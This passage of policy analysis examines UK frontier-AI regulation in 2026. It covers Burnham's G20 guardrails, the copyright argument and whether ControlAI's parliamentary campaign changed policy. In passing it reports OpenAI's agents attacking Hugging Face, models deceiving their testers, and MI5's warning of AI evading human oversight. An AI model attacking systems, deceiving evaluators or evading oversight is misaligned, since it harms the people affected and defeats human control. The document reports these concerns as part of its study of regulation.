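Lord Black took the other side, arguing that big technology companies would not leave over proportionate rules. As proof, he cited Google's announcement, the day before the June debate, that it would give publishers around the world more control over the use of their work. Google made the announcement after Britain's competition authority introduced binding requirements for Google's search business. Black chairs a trade body for news publishers, which benefit from those requirements. His example is also limited, because Google could move some of its AI researchers to California, while its British search customers would stay where they are.

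### Whether copyright law bans superintelligence

Narayan made a bolder argument at Labour's party conference in the autumn. He said Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports him as arguing that the country lacks the energy supply and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" based on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots.

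The second reason reflects a real obstacle. A developer has to copy enormous quantities of text to train a model, and in Britain it generally needs the owners' permission, which is slow and expensive to get from so many people. But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A company can lawfully train a model on material that it owns or has licensed. Using other people's work without a licence may infringe their copyright but is unlikely to be a crime, and the owners normally have to sue to enforce their rights.

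If a company in Leeds trains a model on a million novels without asking anyone, an author first has to find out that it copied her book. She then has to decide whether a claim is worth the legal costs and, if she pursues it, prove it. If she wins, the court may award her damages or order the company to stop using her work. She may also settle out of court and grant a licence that lets the company carry on. A rich developer can treat the risk of being sued partly as a cost to budget for.

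A prohibition would leave no such choice. The state would enforce it even if no private person had a claim, and the developer couldn't buy permission from anyone. Under ControlAI's draft bill, a person who deliberately developed superintelligence could go to prison for life even if they had licensed all the training data.

Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is. A developer can break it by training a harmless poem-writing program on pirated books, yet comply with it while building a system that could disable the police, as long as the developer paid for the data.

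Where the training happens also matters. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing points to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, as the closest that British courts have come to testing the issue. Getty first claimed that Stability had copied its pictures to train the model, but by the time of the trial it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and dropped that claim. Narayan could reply that he was talking only about building superintelligence in Britain. But Sobel's bill would also ban anyone from deploying or operating it there, and a shortage of British data centres would not stop a company from running its model abroad and selling access to British customers.

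The shortage is not a legal rule either, and the government is spending money to end it. In July a minister told peers about its investment in infrastructure and AI growth zones. If that policy succeeds, the first half of Narayan's argument will no longer hold.

He was probably right in practice, since few companies would choose Britain for their largest training runs. But if frontier development is already illegal in Britain, ministers can hardly object that a new law on it would drive it away.

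### Burnham takes the issue to the G20

Burnham's government raised the rank of the AI minister, and Narayan began attending Cabinet. The government took longer to say what it wanted to do about frontier AI. Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan (2026) denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosed an article he had written for *The Times*. He neither promised a bill nor ruled one out, saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

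By then Burnham had chosen to act internationally. In his first speech to the UN General Assembly, which newspapers reported on 23 September, he proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and said he would make the subject central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He compared the task to the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then applied them at home. A few days later, he promised the Labour conference a "new global code" that would capture AI's benefits while being clear about its risks.

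Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported on 22 September that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control. More than 20 countries already supported it, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Burnham said that his G20 plan would bring such efforts together. This makes some sense because the G20 includes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

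The Liaison Committee questioned Burnham on 30 November, three days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack showed that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Alex Sobel, whose bill the government had declined to support, was among the MPs present.

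Burnham used the session to announce his four guardrails: human control, transparency, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. He wants G20 members to agree on them in a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Lloyd had talked mainly about how people use AI, whereas three of Burnham's guardrails are largely about what developers do.

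### Which announcements bind a developer

None of the guardrails places a legal duty on a company. Burnham "asked", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office, AI companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations.

| Measure | Who would have to act | Effect on a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrails | Governments that accept them | None until a country puts them into law |
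| Manchester Compact | G20 members, from November 2027 | None directly, because companies are not members |
| AI Cabinet committee | British ministers | None |
| New international standards | AISI, which will publish proposals for G20 members to discuss | Voluntary |
| Openness and independent evaluation | AI companies | Voluntary |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Binding once in force, but only on a company running a service that the bill covers |

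The cyber bill is the only item in the table that would let a regulator fine anyone. An operator would have to report a serious attack within 24 hours, and a developer that ran its own data centre in Britain might have to comply. But the bill would not require the developer to test a new model before release, or to tell the government if the model had deceived its testers. Burnham acknowledged that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. The government's latest planned amendment would commit ministers only to reviewing whether the rules should cover public services.

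The Compact could be weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul. The G20 cannot make law and relies on its members to carry out its agreements. Companies signed the Seoul commitments themselves, so PauseAI UK could accuse Google of breaking them. If only governments sign the Compact in Manchester, campaigners will not be able to accuse a developer of breaking it.

The government has backed its position with another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, using AI in cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The money should help AISI examine the models it receives, but it does not give AISI the power to make a company hand one over.

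### International principles before a British bill

MPs also asked Burnham whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill. He indicated that countries should agree on common principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and the government has set no timetable for a bill. Ten days earlier, ministers had again stressed the role of existing specialist regulators in their response to the human rights committee's report.

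There is a good case for seeking international agreement before passing national laws. If the main economies agreed on what counts as a dangerous incident and how to test a model, developers could follow one set of rules and could not escape it by moving from London to another G20 country. Burnham's comparison with 2008 also implies that national laws would follow, which would mean he has postponed Labour's manifesto promise rather than abandoned it.

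But the postponement is long. By the November 2027 summit, the promise will be more than three years old, and the next general election must take place by August 2029. A bill introduced after the summit might not take effect until late 2028 or 2029. In June Tarassenko cited Anthropic's prediction of a greater than 50% chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit. Judging by Burnham's first four months in office, Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that his timeline could change dramatically.

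Agreement is also far from certain. Hours before Burnham's UN speech, President Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. The G20 works by consensus, so one member's objection could block a text strong enough to satisfy ControlAI. If members weaken the text until all of them accept it, a British bill may have little to put into law.

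American policy is a little less hostile to oversight than Trump's speech suggests. That June he had issued an order on government review of frontier models before release, although two peers in the Lords debate disagreed about whether the review was compulsory. Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to Trump when he spoke to MPs. He may have wanted language that Washington could accept.

Britain could also prepare a bill while it negotiates. Lord Thomas, a former lord chief justice, saw merit in transnational regulation but told the June debate that Britain should start with its own principles. A short bill giving AISI a right to test models would not obviously conflict with the Compact. It would also give Burnham something to show other governments, which might reasonably ask why Britain wants rules it hasn't adopted itself.

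### The pressures on ministers

Growth is the best documented influence on policy because ministers themselves cite it. The government asked the 19 regulators for plans to enable innovation, and its Regulating for Growth Bill has the same purpose. Even Burnham's international campaign has an economic purpose. In a written parliamentary answer on 27 November, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said that Britain wanted to address the most critical risks "to drive adoption and enable growth". He said the details would come after the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

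It is harder to show that American opposition delayed the bill. Trump's hostility to global rules and the British government's talks with Washington about AISI's access to models are both documented, but there is no public evidence that the Trump administration asked Britain to drop its bill. The closest to inside testimony comes from Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister under Starmer, who said that AISI's special access to American models was "partly why" the government would want to stay aligned with the United States. Jones knows how such decisions are made, but he was explaining why Britain had not signed the Finnish-led declaration. His explanation could plausibly apply to the bill too, but that is an inference.

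AI companies have access to ministers. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before he met the Liaison Committee, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. According to the transcript Byrne published, Burnham told him that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies, AISI and other leaders. This is direct evidence that the industry influenced the prime minister, but towards saying more about the risks. He did not say that any company had asked him to support or oppose a British law.

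Critics suspect that companies used their access to delay legislation. In November 2025 a peer asked whether the lack of a bill on AI and copyright would show the influence of big technology companies on the government. Lloyd said it would be premature to decide on legislation before talks with the creative industries finished, and did not respond to the accusation. Companies might well prefer global principles to a British law with penalties. Departments have recorded hundreds of meetings with the industry, but that doesn't show what anyone asked for or whether ministers agreed.

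Ministers have also put pressure on the companies. By the time of Burnham's UN speech, officials had told AI developers that Britain expected full visibility over new models, and had threatened to legislate otherwise. The threat may have helped AISI regain access in October, and it gives ministers a reason to keep a bill in reserve. But after more than two years without a bill, companies have less reason to believe the threat.

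## Measuring what the campaigns achieved

Officials who threaten AI companies with legislation are doing something campaigners have wanted since 2024, but the campaigns may not be the reason. To judge the campaigns fairly, it helps to separate four outcomes: signatures on a statement, time in Parliament, a change in government policy, and a law.

Signatures are the easiest result to attribute to a campaign. ControlAI wrote its statement and collected the signatures, so it can take credit for the list, but it is harder to tell whether signing changed what anyone did afterwards. For a debate, good evidence would be a member saying that a campaign helped bring it about. Government policy is harder to trace because ministers rarely say who persuaded them. To claim credit, a campaign would need an official who credited it, a policy with an unusual feature nobody else had proposed, or a change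 that came before any other likely cause. For a law, the best evidence would be wording that can be traced from the campaign's draft to the Act.

### ControlAI and eight other campaigns

The 2026 study by lgonza and a co-author is the most detailed attempt to measure ControlAI's record. Their ties to ControlAI gave them a reason to want a good result.

The study compares ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen for variety. Zero Hour and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaigned for climate laws, and Greenpeace recruited "climate voters" before the 2024 election. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organised Conservative MPs on opposing sides of climate policy. The People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign asked local councillors to sign a pledge, and the charity Results UK lobbies on international development.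 For each campaign, the study gives how many people signed, how long it took, the staff involved, and how demanding and unfamiliar the request was.

By this measure ControlAI gained about 94 politicians a year, or 31 per adviser. The People's Pledge came closest on speed, with 87 MPs in about 12 months. The study concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the fastest and most efficient in recent British political history.

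However, the comparison mixes different kinds of support. ControlAI's 94 a year includes members of the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. The Big Ask's 412 signatures were on an early day motion, which MPs can sign but almost never debate. Results UK's total of 375 is for membership of all-party groups over 40 years, and Greenpeace's 223,737 pledges came from voters.

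All eight campaigns were also well known and relatively successful, so comparing ControlAI with them sets a high standard. But because the sample includes no failures, nobody can use it to estimate how often a campaign with a hundred signatures goes on to achieve anything.

The authors acknowledge that gaining signatures is not the same as changing policy, and that some politicians might have reached the same views without a briefing. They also can't separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it. Even so, they conclude that funding ControlAI is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Their comparison gives staff numbers but no budgets, and it doesn't estimate how much a signature reduces the risk. The evidence supports the much narrower claim that ControlAI recruits politicians quickly with a small team.

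### Counting only MPs and peers

Zero Hour is the fairest comparison with ControlAI because it is also a small group that asks individual parliamentarians to support a specific position, in its case the Climate and Nature Bill. It has gained the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020. Those figures cover only Westminster, so the comparison leaves out ControlAI's signatories from the devolved legislatures.

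| | ControlAI | Zero Hour |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 16 months to May 2026 | About 5.5 years |
| MPs and peers | 93 | 246 |
| MPs and peers a year | About 70 | About 45 |
| MPs a year | About 35 | About 35 |
| Peers a year | About 35 | About 10 |
| MPs and peers a year for each parliamentary adviser | About 23 | 22 to 45 |

ControlAI is still faster overall, but its whole advantage comes from the Lords. The two groups have recruited MPs at the same rate, assuming that ControlAI's 93 parliamentarians are split almost equally between the Houses, as lgonza reports. ControlAI also loses its lead in efficiency, since Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, though many volunteers supported them.

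Counting from September 2024 instead of December reduces ControlAI's rate from 70 a year to about 56, which is still faster than Zero Hour.

Zero Hour may once have recruited faster than its average over five and a half years suggests, because that period includes slow stretches that a 16-month campaign has not yet had, and because the 2024 election replaced about half of all MPs. But Zero Hour was seeking support on a subject Parliament had already passed laws on, whereas most of ControlAI's recruits knew little about AI.

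### What voters already thought

lgonza also gives ControlAI credit for starting without the advantages that other campaigns had, such as founders with contacts in Parliament, celebrity supporters or existing public feeling about the issue. On public feeling, this is doubtful. In January 2025, only weeks after the study's start date, YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. TIME reported that, besides the 87% who wanted proof of safety before release, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI.

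The study treats almost the same level of support as an advantage for the People's Pledge, because YouGov had found 61% in favour of a referendum before that campaign began. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because many voters had held opinions about Europe for years, while many of those who wanted to outlaw superintelligence had probably not thought about it before YouGov asked. The questions, as TIME reported them, also didn't require people to weigh safety against growth or better public services.

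A larger survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which itself favours stronger rules, and the Alan Turing Institute found similar support for regulation. They questioned 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025. 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulation, up from 62% about two years earlier, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. Because the question about stopping a product concerned products in use, ControlAI and ministers who want to regulate AI at the point of use could equally cite the answer.

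Both surveys came too early to show whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. Ahmed wrote in July 2026 that public support was high, but gave no figures. To measure how opinion had changed, a pollster would have to repeat the January 2025 questions in the same words. Even then, the pollster could not tell how much of any change came from two years of campaigning and how much from a summer of AI incidents.

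### Whether recruitment slowed

ControlAI's support among parliamentarians grew during 2025. By May, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and about a third had signed, which suggests a total of roughly 24. In November, ControlAI (2025) named Lord Goldsmith as its 90th supporter, less than a week after announcing that it had 85. Hersey reported that it had passed 100 on 9 December.

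| Date | Supporters | Approximate gain a month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 | |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | 11 |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 | 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | 5 |
| August 2026 | More than 125 | Unknown |

Recruitment was fastest in the second half of 2025, then fell by about half. The two Lords debates and the tabling of the amendment on shutting down AI systems took place during the slower months and may have taken up some of the advisers' time.

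The trend since May is less clear. In August ControlAI's home page gave the total as "over 125", but the actual number could have been well above that, because the group rounds down and doesn't always update its pages. In May, for example, it still claimed "100+" supporters above a list of about 120 names. Some supporters had also left office. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments two days after the May count, and most of the remaining hereditary peers had just lost their seats. If ControlAI removed former members from its total, it would have had to recruit replacements to keep the total from falling.

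One reader of a post about ControlAI asked whether ten times the money could win over 350 MPs. At the present rate of about 35 a year, the group would need roughly eight more years to reach a majority of the Commons. At least one general election would take place in that time, and supporters could lose their seats. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and only 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has supporters in more parties, but over half the MPs on its list are Labour, so it would lose many of them in a heavy Labour defeat.

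A campaign that persuades the government can succeed without signatures from a majority of MPs, because most governing-party MPs will then vote as their whips ask, but it still needs its supporters to do more than sign.

### What a signature is worth

That post, *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, argued that ControlAI had proved cautious experts wrong about what politicians would listen to. A commenter replied that only 35 of the 112 supporters in early 2026 were MPs, and looked up what five of them had said about AI. Ben Lake had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images made with Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate.

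The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion from 3 February on protecting children and vulnerable adults from AI chatbots. The critic argued that if so many MPs would sign that motion, 35 signatures on ControlAI's statement were not very impressive. The comparison is a little unfair, since protecting children is a much safer cause for an MP than preventing human extinction.

ControlAI's side answered that experts had told the group politicians could not hear about extinction at all, and that 112 of them had now put their names to it. This is a good answer to those experts, but it doesn't address the critic's question of whether any MP treats the danger as a priority. Five MPs are too few to settle that, but the method could be extended to every signatory by counting how often each raised advanced AI in Parliament before and after signing, and comparing them with similar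 members who never signed. This would take time, but the parliamentary record is public.

The September letter to Andy Burnham is better evidence of commitment because it asked for more. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May. Not everyone who signed the letter was among those 93, so these totals don't show that about three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters accepted a ban on superintelligence. Of the five signatories Stan mentions, Robin Butler, John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster were on ControlAI's list in May, but the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin was not.

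Circumstances also changed between the two counts, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Britain got a new prime minister. Some people may have signed the letter who would have refused in May, and some supporters of regulation may have been away when ControlAI asked them to sign. Even so, the letter makes it hard to dismiss the statement as something members signed without thinking.

### Who won the debates

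The evidence that ControlAI made a difference is strongest for debating time in the House of Lords. Lord Hunt thanked the group at the start of his debate on a moratorium, and Lord Fairfax thanked it in his own debate. Neither was obliged to, and both debates were about ControlAI's main subject.

Fairfax had another source, though. According to the House of Lords Library, his question to the government cited MI5's warning about AI that evades human oversight. His thanks to ControlAI don't show whether the group first made him worried or helped him when he was already worried.

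The importance of a debate can also be overstated. The critic on LessWrong pointed out that the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day. The head of CeSIA, a French group that also tries to raise awareness of AI risks, disagreed and called the two debates impressive. A short debate requires very little of the government, but it was a reasonable result for about three salaries, given that most members had never heard of the subject.

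PauseAI UK can make a similar claim about the Westminster Hall debate, because Iqbal Mohamed thanked its staff. ControlAI can claim more credit for the amendment on AI emergencies, which it helped to draft, and the bill to ban superintelligence, which it wrote. Alex Sobel might have proposed something without its help, but the text would have been different.

### Why AI was in the news in autumn 2026

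The campaigns' influence is much harder to isolate once the government starts to change its position. By the autumn, ministers were talking about loss of control and international rules, and the press and select committees were paying close attention. The campaigns had pushed for this, but four other developments could explain at least part of it.

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face within days. Baroness Berger, one of ControlAI's supporters, told Ahmed it was significant that the new prime minister had made AI a priority and that his AI minister would attend Cabinet. A new leader can make such changes without being lobbied. Because the two events came so close together, timing alone can't show how much of the change was due to Burnham and how much to the attack by OpenAI's agents.

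At first the attack got less coverage than its seriousness deserved. Berger complained that she had to scroll a long way through her news to find it. But it gave politicians who were already concerned a real case to cite. On PoliticsHome, Sobel used it to argue for his shutdown amendment and urged the Lords to take it up in the autumn. The attack made the amendment easier to defend but didn't prompt it, since he had tabled it four months earlier.

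The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, brought the subject to a far larger audience. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he announced his resignation on X on 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Breese credits him with making the public widely aware of superintelligence.

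ControlAI had already drafted the bill, so Coxon can't be the reason it existed, but he is probably the reason for much of the coverage that followed. IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports on the parliamentarians' letter, and its headline goes on to mention an Anthropic insider's warning of human extinction. Journalists also linked Coxon, or the alarm around him, to events that had started much earlier. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) begins with "surging market panic" about extinction, although the human rights committee had opened its inquiry 14 months before and was mainly concerned with other harms.

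Interest in a ban was growing before Coxon's posts spread. On the day Coxon resigned, Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) described bills in Britain and the United States and linked them to fears of AI systems escaping human control. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that industry and governments were also calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development. A campaign aimed at British MPs is unlikely to be the main cause if the same demands were spreading in two countries at once.

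The United States is an imperfect comparison, because ControlAI lobbies there too. By May it had met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices. The Finnish-led declaration on human control of AI is a better test. More than 20 countries had supported it by September, but ControlAI reports briefing politicians in only four countries, so most of the governments that supported the declaration must have had other reasons for concern.

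The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions cannot explain Sobel's bill, Burnham's UN speech or the business committee's report, because it happened after them, in the last week of November. It may have influenced what Burnham told MPs on 30 November. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). If people directed the attack, it was a case of misuse, and a ban on superintelligence would have done little to prevent it.

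Burnham did identify AISI as one influence on his thinking. He told MPs that the world was at a "tipping point", and *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited AISI's warning that AI could advance faster than people can control it. AISI is part of the government and has seen unreleased models, so a prime minister would naturally trust it more than a campaign group.

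ControlAI briefed officials in the prime minister's office and, by May 2026, had given them a draft bill. There is no public sign that they used it, and the government declined to support the bill Sobel introduced in September. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact doesn't include the ban that would most clearly show ControlAI's influence.

The incidents and the change of prime minister therefore seem to explain the government's new tone better than the campaigns do. The campaigns probably did more to prepare Parliament to respond. Because of two years of briefings, British MPs already had a bill on the subject when Coxon's warning spread around the world, and ControlAI had a list of people to ask for support.

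### From signatures to an Act

None of the AI safety campaigns has changed the law. lgonza's study includes a climate campaign that is widely credited with doing so, the Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005. The government announced a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months later, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

lgonza puts the Big Ask's 18 months beside the 16 that ControlAI took to collect 125 signatures, as if the two were similar achievements. They are not, because one campaign had a government bill and the other had a list of names. When the government announced its programme in May 2026, 17 months into ControlAI's campaign by the study's count, it included no AI bill.

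Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign had far more support than ControlAI's. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 64% of MPs signed its motion. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent a little over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and about 7% of MPs had signed its statement. The Big Ask also needed less explaining, since most people accepted by 2005 that climate change was real. That makes it hard to know how much the campaign contributed to the Climate Change Act, and critics who doubt ControlAI's influence should be equally careful about crediting Friends of the Earth.

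The People's Pledge had help from inside the governing party. In October 2011, seven months after its launch, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips to vote for a referendum on EU membership. Britain did not hold one until 2016. Labour MPs have signed ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored its amendment, but they have not yet had to vote against their own government on frontier AI.

If that changes, it will most likely be through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that passing the amendment could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition is distinctive enough to be recognisable in the finished Act, which would give ControlAI the clearest proof of influence available to any of the three groups. A full frontier AI law would take longer. To match the Big Ask's three and a half years, ControlAI would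 need one by about June 2028, seven months after the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to agree his international principles.
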